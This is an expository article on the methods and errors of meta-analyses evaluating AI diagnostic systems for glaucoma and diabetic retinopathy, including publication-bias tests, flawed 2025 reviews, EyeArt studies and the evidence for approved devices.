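A pooled figure is useful for a clinical question only if the studies addressed roughly the same question. A doctor deciding whether to increase treatment wants to know whether a patient's field will get worse. An average of systems that predict field loss, detect thinning and separate disease from ageing does not show how often any of them would be right about that patient. Papers that cite such an average also tend to omit its qualifications. For example, *Progress in the Synthesis of Evidence in Glaucoma* (Piyasena, Virgili and Azuara-Blanco, 2026) quotes Ling's 92% and 93% for photographs without mentioning the lower results from external validation.

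But a health service considering screening needs estimates of missed cases and false alarms, and it cannot get these from a list of 13 studies with no average. Piyasena and colleagues used an average sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 92% for ordinary OCT measurements to calculate that only about 23% of positive results would be correct at a prevalence of 2.93%. The same calculation for AI on photographs gives 28% with Ling's overall averages and 18% with the external ones.

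Refusing to pool results also does not stop people from averaging them. Alzahrani's team calculated plain means, which give Lee's 45 eyes as much weight as Hou's 4,211 and have no confidence intervals. A reader who scans the list will probably estimate a similar average. A meta-analysis at least makes its weights and uncertainty explicit.

It is better to pool only studies that share a definition and to list the rest individually. Judging by their titles, five of Alzahrani's 13 studies aimed to detect or predict worsening of the visual field. Their AUCs range from 0.81 to 0.97, or from 0.81 to 0.90 without Hou's study, which used algorithmic labels. Five studies are still too few for a reliable prediction interval, and detecting a loss is easier than predicting one. But this narrower range is easier to interpret than the review's overall mean, because these studies all appear to concern worsening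 of the visual field.

A larger review of progression covered 43 studies, according to Optometry Times' *AI models show promise but face significant hurdles in predicting glaucoma progression* (2026). The review includes recommendations specific to glaucoma on study design, reporting and external validation, according to Eyewire's *Study finds AI shows promise in predicting glaucoma progression*. If researchers also adopted common definitions of progression, later reviewers could sensibly combine more studies.

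### What subgroup analysis and meta-regression can settle

In a subgroup analysis, reviewers pool different kinds of study separately and compare the averages. Meta-regression does this within one model and can also handle numerical characteristics, such as the year of publication. For sensitivity, a simple version is

$$\text{logit}(Se_i) = \mu + \beta x_i + u_i$$

where $x_i$ might be 1 for external validation and 0 for internal, and $u_i$ is the variation between studies that remains unexplained. For photographs, Ling's two averages correspond to a β of about −0.8, which means that the share of missed cases doubles from 7% to 14%.

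Such an analysis, with dozens of datasets, can show that results differ between groups of studies, but it gives much weaker evidence of why. For example, externally validated studies may also have used stricter diagnoses or included milder disease. Testing the same system in both internal and external validation gives better evidence, and Ling's list includes four systems tested this way: one from an Australian team and three from teams led by MacCormick, Phene and Noury.

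| System | Internal sensitivity, specificity | External sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Australian team, photographs | 89%, 97% | 87%, 87% |
| MacCormick, photographs | 100%, 98% | 90%, 79% |
| Phene, photographs | 80%, 90% | 80%, 85%; 85%, 80% |
| Noury, OCT | 86%, 78% | 73%, 73%; 93%, 71%; 79%, 79% |

Specificity fell in six of the seven external tests, while sensitivity fell in four, stayed the same in one and rose in two. Noury's system also accounts for 2,677 of the 2,873 images in the pooled external result for OCT, so that result provides little evidence about OCT systems in general.

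Comparing subgroups of studies can also show how a definition affects results, if enough studies differ on it. *Depression and Depressive Symptoms in Glaucoma*, a 2026 meta-analysis that does not involve AI, compared 11 studies that identified glaucoma from examinations or medical records with four that relied on patients' own reports. The odds of depression were 3.9 times as high in people with glaucoma as in people without it in the first group of studies, and 1.2 times as high in the second (P = 0.002). Differences between the patients may explain part of this gap, since people recruited at clinics may be more ill than people who answer surveys.

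Most reviews of AI have too few studies to test which study characteristics affect accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Anti-VEGF Treatment Response*, a review of AI that predicts how well injections will work for diabetic macular oedema, tested at least five characteristics in an analysis with only six results. Risk of bias seemed to affect sensitivity (P = 0.045), but with three levels of risk, each level had only about two results. If five characteristics made no difference, independent tests of them would still produce at least one P value below 0.05 in 23% of reviews. *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Surgical Planning in Glaucoma* was more cautious. It pooled four studies, left out I² as unstable, and explored subgroups only in words.

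Small reviews are also likely to miss real effects. If studies varied as much as those in Ling's photograph data, reviewers would need about 30 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of missed cases. With three in each group, the chance is about one in seven at best. *Deep learning versus ophthalmologists for screening for glaucoma on fundus examination* (2021) reports that no factor influenced its results, but its analysis may have been unable to detect such an effect.

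## Diabetic retinopathy reviews of 2025: publication bias and errors in the reviews themselves

AI for diabetic retinopathy is easier to review than AI for glaucoma because graders of diabetic retinopathy mostly use similar severity scales. In spring 2025, three teams published meta-analyses on the subject within about seven weeks. Their results are hard to reconcile, partly because the reviewers made mistakes.

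### Three reviews and 51 studies

*Deep learning-based optical coherence tomography and retinal images* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well deep learning detects retinopathy on OCT scans and photographs. *The efficacy of artificial intelligence in diabetic retinopathy screening* (Alqahtani, Alshareef and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with doctors. A third review compared AI with human graders, separately for photographs taken with and without pupil-widening eye drops.

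| | Bi | Alqahtani | Pupil-dilation review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 18 March | 22 April | 7 May |
| Databases searched | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Studies | 10 or 11 | 18 | 25 |
| Stated size | 188,268 images and scans | 214,463 patients | 613,690 images |
| Sensitivity of AI | "1.88" | 87.7% | 95% dilated, 90% or 92% undilated |
| Specificity of AI | "1.33" | 90.6% | 87% dilated, 94% undilated |

The three searches covered overlapping years, but each pair of reviews shares only one study, and no study is in all three. Their 54 entries cover 51 different studies. Entry criteria partly explain the small overlap, since Alqahtani and colleagues excluded retrospective studies and the pupil-dilation review includes 13 of them. But it also includes eight prospective studies published since 2019, only one of which is in Alqahtani's review. All three teams registered their protocols in 2024 in PROSPERO,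 a public register where they could have looked for each other's plans.

The shared studies are a useful check, because two teams extracted data from the same paper.

| Shared study | Sensitivity in one review | Sensitivity in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Li, China | 85% (Alqahtani) | 77% (pupil-dilation review) |
| Nunez do Rio, India | 72% (Alqahtani) | 91% (Bi) |
| Surya, India | 83% (Bi) | 81% (pupil-dilation review) |

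Papers often contain several analyses, which may explain the 19-point gap for Nunez do Rio's study, but neither team states which analysis it used.

The reviews' stated sample sizes are also unreliable. Of Alqahtani's 214,463 "patients", 164,660 are procedures from a single French study, and a Thai study that used two cameras contributes a separate total for each. The 613,690 images in the pupil-dilation review include many that were never used to test accuracy. The review lists 75,137 images for one American study whose 2x2 table contains only about 1,750. Bi and colleagues reached a total of 188,268 by adding the number of people in four studies to the number of images in seven others.

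### Averages for AI and for doctors

Alqahtani and colleagues report that AI had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.6%, compared with 75.1% and 94.1% for doctors. They call the AI's performance superior, although it raised more false alarms. Their table gives the doctors' accuracy for only four of the 18 studies, so the two averages mostly describe different patients. In the three studies with figures in the table for both AI and doctors, AI was at least 26 percentage points more sensitive, but in two of them it was less specific. In one of those two, AI flagged 40% of healthy people, compared with 3% for the retina specialists.

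Alqahtani and colleagues divided the AI studies into those that used photographs alone and those that used photographs and OCT. Both groups had a pooled sensitivity of 93%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 87.7%. The confidence interval of 87.0% to 88.4% is also far too narrow for studies whose sensitivities range from 72% to 100%. Adding up the counts as if all the patients, including some 8,500 with the disease, had taken part in one study would give an interval of about this width. The reviewers say they used a bivariate model, which would have given a wider interval.

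The review also concludes that adding OCT made no significant difference. Only two studies are in the OCT group. In one, the American trial of IDx-DR, the AI read only photographs, and the OCT scans were part of the reference standard. For the other, the review's table has a question mark in place of the AI's accuracy.

The pupil-dilation review's pooled sensitivity of 90% for manual grading of dilated eyes comes from two results of one study, the 2017 evaluation in Singapore. For referable disease, the review's counts for the graders add up to 112,648, the number of images in all 11 of that study's test sets, but they give the percentages from the main test, which had 35,948 eyes. The reviewers probably applied the percentages to the wrong total, which makes the evidence look about three times as large as it was.

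The same review gives a sensitivity of 25% for the Singapore AI system, which detected 90.5% of referable eyes. The 25% is the system's positive predictive value, 3,057 true positives divided by the total of true positives and 9,172 false positives. The table repeats the false positives in the column where the false negatives should be. The 77% sensitivity given for Li's study is wrong for the same reason. The mistake probably did not affect the pooled results, because seven of the 17 sensitivities listed for dilated eyes are below 60%, and the 17 could hardly average the pooled figure of 95%. But anyone who used the table to check the average, or copied its counts into a later review, would get badly wrong results.

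### Funnel plots and Egger's test

Of the three teams, Alqahtani's and Bi's tested for publication bias with a funnel plot, a graph with each study's result on one axis and its precision on the other. Large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with poor results remain unpublished, one side of the wide end will be missing.

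A funnel plot needs one number per study, so reviewers usually combine sensitivity and specificity in the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR):

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{TP \times TN}{FP \times FN}$$

The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) compares the odds of a positive result in people with the disease and in people without it. A test that does no better than chance has a DOR of 1, and a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a DOR of 81. Alqahtani and colleagues found a DOR of 153.79 for AI. Their abstract swaps the DOR with another statistic and so gives it as 0.94, which would make AI slightly worse than chance. Their overall sensitivity and specificity imply a DOR of only about 69. The 93% sensitivity and 92% specificity in their photograph group imply 153, which is further evidence that they calculated the main averages differently from the rest.

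Egger's test checks the symmetry of a funnel plot by regressing the studies' results on their standard errors. Alqahtani's team obtained a P value of 0.047 and concluded that publication bias was likely. The test was designed for trials of treatments, where effects are usually modest and the groups about equal in size. Diagnostic studies are different, and the formula for the standard error shows why this matters:

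$$SE(\ln \text{DOR}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{TP}+\frac{1}{FN}+\frac{1}{FP}+\frac{1}{TN}}$$

The smallest of the four counts has the most influence on the standard error. Suppose two studies each include 200 people with the disease and 200 without it. In the first, sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, so there are 40 false negatives and 40 false positives, and the standard error is 0.25. In the second, both are 98%, so there are four of each error, and the standard error is 0.71. The studies are the same size, but the more accurate one looks much smaller on a funnel plot. A set of such studies will seem to show that small studies have better results, even when no study is missing.

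Deeks, Macaskill and Irwig (2005), in *The performance of tests of publication bias and other sample size effects*, measured how often this happens. They simulated meta-analyses of 20 studies, with 20 to 2,000 participants per study and no studies unpublished. A test at the 5% level should then give a false alarm in 5% of meta-analyses. The table compares Egger's test with the alternative they proposed, now known as Deeks' test.

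| Simulated studies | False alarms, Egger's test | False alarms, Deeks' test |
|---|---|---|
| Useless test (DOR 1), equal groups | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| DOR 231, threshold favours specificity | 25.0% | 3.9% |
| DOR 231, 5% of participants have the disease | 33.9% | 3.6% |
| DOR 231, accuracy varies between studies | 24.4% | 1.5% |

A DOR of 231 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 94% each, a level common in studies of AI for eye disease. Alqahtani's review has a DOR of 154, many of its studies include relatively few people with the disease, and their thresholds vary. A P value just below 0.05 from Egger's test is therefore very weak evidence of publication bias.

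### Deeks' test

Deeks' test replaces the standard error with a measure that depends only on how many people took part. The effective sample size of a study with *a* diseased and *b* healthy people is

$$ESS = \frac{4ab}{a+b}$$

With 100 diseased and 900 healthy people, the effective sample size is 4 × 100 × 900/1,000, or 360. For this purpose, the study is equivalent to one with 180 people in each group, because the small number of diseased people limits what the study can establish about sensitivity. With 500 people in each group, the effective sample size would be 1,000.

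The test fits a straight line to the studies, giving each a weight equal to its effective sample size:

$$\ln(\text{DOR}_i) = \alpha + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{ESS_i}}$$

If β is clearly above zero, smaller studies tend to report higher accuracy.

Deeks and colleagues illustrate the difference with 14 studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the legs. Egger's test gave a P value of 0.006, and the new test gave 0.89. Two studies with 100% specificity caused most of the discrepancy. These studies had by far the largest standard errors, but they were not small, ranking sixth and ninth of the 14 by effective sample size.

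The choice of test has also changed researchers' conclusions about diagnostic studies in general. *Asymmetric funnel plots and publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy*, published in 2002, examined 28 meta-analyses and found that smaller studies reported greater accuracy in many of them. When Deeks and colleagues reanalysed the same 28, Egger's test was significant at the 10% level in 12, while their own test was significant in only three.

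Van Enst, Ochodo and colleagues (2014), in *Investigation of publication bias in meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, applied the two tests to 92 real meta-analyses. The tests gave the same result in 66% of them, about as often as chance would predict, since both are usually negative. Egger's was the most common choice among 41 reviews that had tested for publication bias, and Alqahtani's and Bi's teams still used it in 2025, although Cochrane's handbook for diagnostic reviews advises against it.

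### Why a better test would not settle the question

Deeks' test gives few false alarms, but it often misses bias when true accuracy varies between studies. In Alqahtani's review, the confidence interval for the DOR runs from 80 to 297, which implies a between-study standard deviation of roughly 1.4 on the logarithmic scale. About a third of studies would then have a true DOR below 40 or above 600. A test at the 5% level would have only about a one in six chance of detecting bias amid that much variation if the nine smallest of the 18 studies overstated the DOR by a factor of two on average. A non-significant result is therefore little evidence against bias.

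The DOR can also hide the most important bias, which is in sensitivity and specificity. In another simulation, Deeks and colleagues removed half of the studies, mostly those with low sensitivity. Most of the removed studies had high thresholds, so they also had high specificity. Average sensitivity rose from 87% to 94% and average specificity fell from 86% to 75%, but the DOR rose only from 37 to 44, and a funnel plot of DORs would probably look normal. A clinic that relied on the published average would expect to miss 6% of cases but would miss 13%.

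When a funnel plot really is asymmetric, unpublished studies are only one possible reason. Small studies may also have recruited different patients from large ones. If small teams mostly test their systems on obvious disease and healthy volunteers, while large studies come from screening programmes, the small studies will report higher accuracy even if every study is published. Large studies can also be the more biased ones. Deeks and colleagues point out that a large study assembled from a clinical database may be of poorer quality than a small one whose doctors recruited patients carefully.

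It is unclear how publication bias would arise in diagnostic accuracy studies. Researchers who test a treatment may not publish a non-significant result, but most accuracy studies have no hypothesis to reject and no P value. van Enst and colleagues found little direct evidence of publication bias. One comparison of registered accuracy studies with later publications found selective publication but was too small for firm conclusions, and a study that followed up conference abstracts on stroke found none. Results for commercial AI may be missing for more obvious reasons. A developer may not want a poor result published, and a company can decline to have its product tested at all, which a funnel plot cannot detect.

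Alqahtani's team responded to the asymmetry with trim-and-fill, which removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side of the funnel plot until the rest are symmetrical, then takes the centre of the remaining studies as the corrected average. It then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side. *Testing for Publication Bias in Diagnostic Meta-Analysis* (Bürkner and Doebler, 2022) recommends the method for detecting asymmetry when a meta-analysis is large enough. Using it to correct an average also requires assuming that missing studies caused the asymmetry.

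Alqahtani and colleagues present a filled-in plot, but they do not report the number of studies added or a corrected DOR in the text. The sensitivity and specificity in their abstract are uncorrected. Even with a corrected DOR, a clinic could not work out how many cases the systems miss, because many pairs of sensitivity and specificity have the same DOR.

### A sensitivity of 1.88

The abstract of Bi and colleagues' review reports "a pooled sensitivity of 1.88" for deep learning, with a confidence interval from 1.45 to 2.44, and a pooled specificity of 1.33. Sensitivity and specificity are proportions, so neither can exceed 1.

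In the results section, the same 1.88, with the same interval, is an odds ratio for completing an eye examination, not a sensitivity. It compares young people with diabetes who were offered an AI examination with others who received standard care. If half of those receiving standard care had their eyes examined, an odds ratio of 1.88 would mean that about 65% of those offered the AI examination did. This is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how accurately the AI reads an image. The impossible limits in the 2021 review of medical imaging came instead from a poor method of calculating an interval around a plausible estimate.

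An odds ratio of this kind requires two groups of patients, and only four of the listed studies have them. The 1.88 probably combines results from some of these four. One is a trial of AI eye examinations in 164 young people. Two others, a trial of ultra-widefield photography and a 2002 evaluation of a digital photography system, do not appear to involve AI, and the review's table names no machine learning model for either. The 2002 study predates the start of the search period by 15 years.

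The "specificity" of 1.33 is also an odds ratio, described in the results as a comparison of detection accuracy with and without AI. Its interval, 0.97 to 1.84, includes 1, the value for no difference, but Bi and colleagues call the improvement significant and give a P value below 0.001. The interval implies a P value of about 0.08. For the 1.88, they give 0.031, but the interval implies a value far below 0.001. The reported P values may come from tests of heterogeneity, which forest plots often display. If so, the studies did differ from one another, and the review's conclusion that there was "no heterogeneity" is wrong. The reviewers based that conclusion partly on Egger's test, which does not measure heterogeneity.

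Another table lists odds ratios for seven studies, from 0.785 to 0.987. Odds ratios below 1 would mean that AI did worse than the comparison, but Bi and colleagues interpret them as "good boosting results". The numbers are almost certainly percentages written as decimals. For one study, the odds ratio of 0.785 matches its sensitivity of 78.55%, and the upper limit of its confidence interval, 0.8378, matches its accuracy of 83.78%. For another, the two limits match two accuracy figures that the review quotes elsewhere, 90.15% and 97.93%. The "confidence intervals" therefore seem to be ranges between reported results, which do not measure uncertainty due to chance.

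So the review contains no pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy, although its title and abstract indicate that it does. It also contains very little about OCT. The table lists OCT images for only one study, the trial of ultra-widefield photography.

Bi and colleagues judged risk of bias with RoB 2.0, Cochrane's tool for randomised trials. Its questions cover, for example, whether patients were randomly allocated to treatments and whether they kept to their assigned treatment. These questions don't apply to a study in which an algorithm reads a collection of images, and the tool has no question about how the researchers chose the images or whether the reference standard was correct. The reviewers count four randomised trials and six observational studies, but their table lists seven observational studies. One of the four studies they count as randomised trials evaluated an algorithm on a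 dataset of 3,662 images. They also scored every study on the Jadad scale, which gives up to five points for randomisation, blinding and an account of dropouts. They gave three observational studies four points, a score that is impossible to reach without points for randomisation.

One passage in the discussion appears to belong to a different subject. It says that deep learning deviates more at points such as the gonion (the angle of the jaw) and the anterior nasal spine, which orthodontists mark on X-rays of the skull, but it cites a study of retinal photographs.

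An editor and two peer reviewers handled Bi and colleagues' article, and the journal accepted it six months after submission. The journal's page for the article showed no correction in December 2025, nine months after publication. Many readers see only the abstract, and an automated search that extracts "pooled sensitivity" from abstracts would collect the figure of 1.88 without the explanation in the results.

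### How often reviewers judge bias

Some reviewers do not assess the quality of the studies they include. Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, audited reviews of AI diagnosis in all fields of medicine, published up to December 2020. Of 48 reviews (50 in the abstract), 12 did not formally assess the quality or risk of bias of their studies. Of the 36 that did, 27 used QUADAS-2.

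The five eye reviews in the audit did better, as all of them assessed quality. Four used QUADAS-2, and the fifth, on glaucoma, used a modified version of the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a tool for cohort and case–control studies.

Across the reviews that used QUADAS-2, 57.5% of the 423 primary studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection. The figures were 37% for flow and timing, 29% for the reference standard and 26% for the index test. The index test figure may be low partly because QUADAS-2 has no standard question about overlap between training and test images. Thirteen review teams reported that they could not assess quality systematically or evaluate certain biases, and eight had adapted an existing tool. Jayakumar and colleagues proposed QUADAS-AI as the remedy.

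All three diabetic retinopathy reviews of 2025 would count as having assessed bias, including the one that used a tool for randomised trials. The audit also found two reviews of brain scans in schizophrenia that used the Jadad scale, another tool for randomised trials. Counting the reviews that assessed bias measures whether reviewers filled in a form, which is easier to check than whether the form suited the studies or affected the conclusions. Alqahtani's team used the right tool and judged that 13 of their 18 studies performed poorly on flow and timing, but included all 18 in their pooled results.

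In the pupil-dilation review, the reviewers applied QUADAS-2 to 16 studies, AXIS (a checklist for cross-sectional research) to five, and the Newcastle–Ottawa scale to four. All 25 studies measured diagnostic accuracy, so QUADAS-2 would have suited every one of them. A study earns a point on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale if the outcome was absent at the start and another if follow-up was long enough. In a test of whether AI can detect retinopathy, some patients must have the disease from the start, and no follow-up is needed. The four studies still scored seven or eight points out of nine, and the reviewers rated them all at low risk of bias. One was Li's study from China, which Alqahtani's team had rated at high risk of bias for patient selection.

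## Reviews of marketed diabetic retinopathy systems in clinical use

The diabetic retinopathy reviews of 2025 averaged results from many algorithms. These averages are of limited use to a screening programme, which has to choose one product. EyeArt, made by the American company Eyenuk, is one of the few products with enough studies for its own meta-analysis. It has had European approval since 2015 and American clearance since 2020. The software analyses fundus photographs and reports within a minute whether a patient has referable or vision-threatening retinopathy.

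### Two meta-analyses of EyeArt

Two teams have pooled the evidence on EyeArt, and each included 17 studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the EyeArt Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Guedes Guedes, Saavedra Santana and colleagues, 2025) covered observational studies published from 2016 to 2024. *Diagnostic Accuracy of EyeArt for Fundus-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a search up to April 2025 and covered 162,695 examinations.

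Wang's team used a bivariate model and found that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 95% (interval 92% to 97%) and a specificity of 81% (74% to 87%) for referable retinopathy. At those rates, in a programme of 10,000 people, 3% of whom have referable disease, EyeArt would miss 15 cases and wrongly flag about 1,840 people. Only 13% of its positive results would be correct.

In their abstract, Guedes Guedes and colleagues report an AUC of 0.932 and a diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) instead of sensitivity and specificity. Their log DOR of 3.96 converts to a DOR of 52 (interval 34 to 81). A DOR of 52 could mean 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity, or 95% sensitivity and 73% specificity. The averages from Wang's team imply a DOR of 81, at the top of the interval from Guedes Guedes and colleagues.

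The two teams may differ partly because Guedes Guedes and colleagues drew conclusions about retinopathy of any grade as well as referable retinopathy. Accuracy can depend heavily on which of these is measured. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports a test of DAIRET, another marketed system, on 1,051 patients in 2025. DAIRET flagged all 25 patients with referable retinopathy but only 85 of the 160 with mild retinopathy. Its sensitivity was therefore 100% for referable disease and 59.5% for any disease, and averaging two such figures would not give the sensitivity for either task.

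Guedes Guedes and colleagues also report no significant heterogeneity in the DOR, although sensitivity and specificity varied. The DOR probably did vary, however. Studies that use one algorithm at different thresholds can have the same DOR but different sensitivity and specificity, but the confidence interval here is too wide for that explanation. If EyeArt's DOR were the same everywhere, and its sensitivity and specificity were those that Wang's team found, 17 studies would give such a wide interval only if a typical study had about 35 people with the disease and 35 without. Studies of EyeArt are usually much larger.

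Wang and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as high for average sensitivity and moderate for average specificity. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals gives prediction intervals of about 64% to 99% for sensitivity and 37% to 97% for specificity. The true ranges are probably somewhat narrower, because this calculation ignores sampling error within the studies, but a new clinic could still see several times as many false alarms as another clinic using the same product.

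Guedes Guedes and colleagues assessed the studies with QUADAS-2 and GRADE, but their abstract contains no ratings or funding information. Wang's team found that specificity varied slightly with the manufacturer's involvement. Most of the studies in that review came from wealthy countries, and only 11 of the 17 tested EyeArt outside the country where it was developed, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025).

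### What still varies when the product is the same

Pooling studies of a single product reduces differences in network design and training images but does not eliminate them. The manufacturer can retrain the network or change the threshold and sell the new version under the old name, so a review that combines ten years of studies may cover several algorithms.

The cameras vary too. American regulators cleared EyeArt for use with three cameras, one from Topcon and two from Canon. But researchers have also tested it on images from a camera attached to a smartphone, as in *Automated diabetic retinopathy detection in smartphone-based fundus photography using artificial intelligence*. An average across both kinds of camera does not show how EyeArt performs with either.

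Eye drops that widen the pupil let in more light and usually produce clearer photographs, but they take time to work and blur the patient's vision for hours. In the largest EyeArt study, *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, 54% of visits did not use drops. The study covered about 107,000 visits to 404 American clinics, so it probably supplied more than 60% of the examinations in Wang's review. The review therefore covered a narrower range of settings than readers might assume from its total of 162,695 examinations.

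### How ungradable images change the result

The share of images that EyeArt cannot grade varies widely between studies. It could not grade images from five of 301 patients (1.7%) in the smartphone study, where all patients had dilating drops, or from 26 of 999 eyes (2.6%) in a subgroup of its American trial. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026), a review of what happens after screening, lists an American primary care clinic that used EyeArt without drops, where 29.4% of images were ungradable.

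*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes the trial subgroup, in which a reading centre found more than mild retinopathy in 207 of 999 eyes. EyeArt could grade 973 of the eyes, including 196 with the disease, so 11 of the 26 ungradable eyes also had it. *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care* reports that EyeArt had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%, so it correctly flagged about 188 of the 196 eyes with the disease and cleared about 684 of the 777 without it.

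- **Excluded.** Sensitivity is 188/196, or 96%.
- **Counted as positive.** The 11 diseased eyes become true positives, and sensitivity is 199/207, or 96%.
- **Counted as missed.** The 11 diseased eyes become false negatives, and sensitivity is 188/207, or 91%.

The choice matters much more in a clinic with many poor images. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have the disease, 30% of people with the disease and 30% of those without it have ungradable images, and EyeArt is as accurate for everyone else as it was in the trial.

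| Ungradable images | Trial: sensitivity | Trial: specificity | Clinic: sensitivity | Clinic: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 96% | 88% | 96% | 88% |
| Counted as positive | 96% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Counted as negative | 91% | 88% | 67% | 92% |

If *u* is the share of diseased people with ungradable images and *v* the share of healthy people with them, the general relations are

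$$Se_{\text{positive}} = u + (1-u)Se \qquad Se_{\text{missed}} = (1-u)Se \qquad Sp_{\text{positive}} = (1-v)Sp$$

where *Se* and *Sp* are the accuracy on gradable images. Two studies of the same software with the same accuracy on readable images could thus report sensitivities of 67% and 97%. In a meta-analysis, this would look like a difference in how well the product works.

Excluding ungradable images can also remove the people most in need of care. In the trial subgroup, 42% of the 26 ungradable eyes had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 20% of the others, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate. The five patients excluded from the smartphone study had cataract, or deposits or bleeding inside the eye, and advanced retinopathy can cause such bleeding.

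A programme that refers everyone with an ungradable image should plan its workload from the second row of the table. The third row is closer to what happens if staff send these people home or they never return for another examination. Wang's team found similar accuracy regardless of how gradable the images were, but this comparison is weak evidence because many of the studies did not define ungradable images consistently or explain how the system processed them.

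### Prospective studies of several products

Uy, Fielding and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, looked for evidence from real-world settings. They included only studies that collected new images from people with diabetes whose retinopathy status was unknown, which excluded two-gate designs and tests on stored images. They posted the review as a preprint in June 2023 and published it that September with the same averages.

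The review included 15 studies from 3,899 records. Eleven studies tested commercial systems, with one testing EyeArt, and four tested the researchers' own systems. Seven studies took place in China, five in India and three in Australia.

| | Patients | Eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 10 | 7 |
| Number analysed | 45,785 | 15,390 |
| Sensitivity (95% CI) | 95.3% (90.6–100) | 91.2% (79.2–100) |
| Specificity (95% CI) | 92.0% (87.6–96.4) | 93.9% (90.6–97.2) |

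The upper limits of exactly 100% come from the same error as the impossible limits in the 2021 review of medical imaging. Calculated on the logit scale, the sensitivity intervals would run from about 88% to 98% for patients and from 70% to 98% for eyes.

One Chinese study supplied 40,665 of the 45,785 patients. About 24% of the patients had referable retinopathy, far more than the prevalences of 2% and 6.5% that the reviewers used to illustrate their results, so the samples do not closely resemble a screening population. Seven of the 15 studies took place only in specialist or hospital settings.

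Uy and colleagues left ungradable images out of their averages because they thought including them would make it harder to judge the AI. Yet they advise clinics to refer patients with such images. At 6.5% prevalence, they calculate 75 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 people screened. If the system could not grade images from 10% of healthy people and the clinic referred those people too, the number would be about 160. The reviewers cite a British guideline that sets a minimum specificity of 95% and a maximum technical failure rate of 5%. Their average specificity is below 95% even without the ungradable images.

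The reviewers also required the reference standard to be human grading of the same photographs that the AI read. The American trial of IDx-DR does not meet this criterion, although its reference standard was better at detecting disease than such grading.

The reviewers' conclusion that AI screening "can be used universally" has little support. They based it on finding similar accuracy in richer and poorer countries, but the only richer country in the main analysis was Australia, with 489 patients. One of the three Australian studies was the test in Midland, in which only two of 193 patients needed referral. The conclusion that AI is more accurate in primary care also has little support, because sensitivity was 99% (interval 97% to 100%) in primary care and 95% (89% to 100%) in specialist settings, and these intervals overlap.

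All 15 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one QUADAS-2 domain. Uy and colleagues added a question about conflicts of interest, which put six studies at high risk. Only three studies reported fixing the threshold in advance. The reviewers had planned to repeat the analysis without the studies at high risk of bias, but every remaining study would have had an unclear risk. They still rated the certainty of both patient-level averages as moderate.

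### The evidence behind approved devices

EyeArt has much more evidence behind it than most products on the market. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, examined the evidence for 36 approved devices in Europe, Australia and the United States. Thirteen of these devices are for screening or detecting diabetic retinopathy alone. This is the study that found poor reporting of patients' age, sex and ethnicity. As a scoping review, it mapped the research without pooling the results, and it did not assess the quality of the studies.

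The team searched for published evaluations of each device up to July 2024, and the median device had two.

| Published evidence | Number |
|---|---|
| Devices with no published evaluation | 7 of 36 (19%) |
| Devices with only one | 8 of 36 (22%) |
| Evaluations independent of the manufacturer | 50 of 131 (38%) |
| Evaluations in which the AI affected patients' care | 11 of 131 (8%) |
| Evaluations that gave the software version | 35 of 131 (27%) |

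The abstract gives 49 independent evaluations, but the text gives 50. Fifty is probably right, because manufacturers funded or co-wrote the other 81. The number of devices without evidence is less certain, because the text gives seven but the evidence table marks only six, four of which detect diabetic retinopathy.

A device without a published evaluation may still have been tested well. Some manufacturers do not publish the studies they submit to regulators, and Ong and colleagues found summaries of the pivotal trials only on the FDA's website. A hospital in Europe or Australia therefore cannot check the evidence its regulator reviewed. Ong and colleagues asked all 28 manufacturers for information, and 18 did not reply.

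Regulators also ask for different evidence. European authorities had approved 35 of the 36 devices, several on the basis of stored data, while the FDA had cleared three, each after a prospective trial at several sites. Ong and colleagues caution that payment rules and other market conditions may also explain why so few devices are sold in the United States.

If nearly three quarters of evaluations do not identify the software version they tested, reviewers of a single product often cannot separate its old versions from new ones or tell whether it has improved. Manufacturer involvement is easier to identify, but it does not prove that a result is wrong. A company's staff may know better than outsiders how to set up the system. They may also choose favourable sites and cameras, which an independent team has less reason to do.

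Only one of the 131 evaluations was a randomised trial.

### Whether more patients attend their referral

A screening test prevents blindness only if people with a positive result see a specialist. Leigh and colleagues asked whether more people do so when AI is part of screening. They found 2,644 articles, and six studies met their criteria. In the pooled result, people referred after AI-assisted screening were 1.89 times as likely to see a specialist as people in the comparison groups (interval 1.18 to 3.03). The absolute difference was 24 percentage points.

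| Setting | Compared with | Attended, AI | Attended, comparison | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people with diabetes | Routine referral of everyone | 64% | 22% | 3.0 |
| US, primary care, EyeArt | Routine referral of earlier patients | 55% | 19% | 3.0 |
| US, IDx-DR | Remote human grading of earlier patients | 35% | 12% | 3.0 |
| China | Human grading | 78% | 58% | 1.3 |
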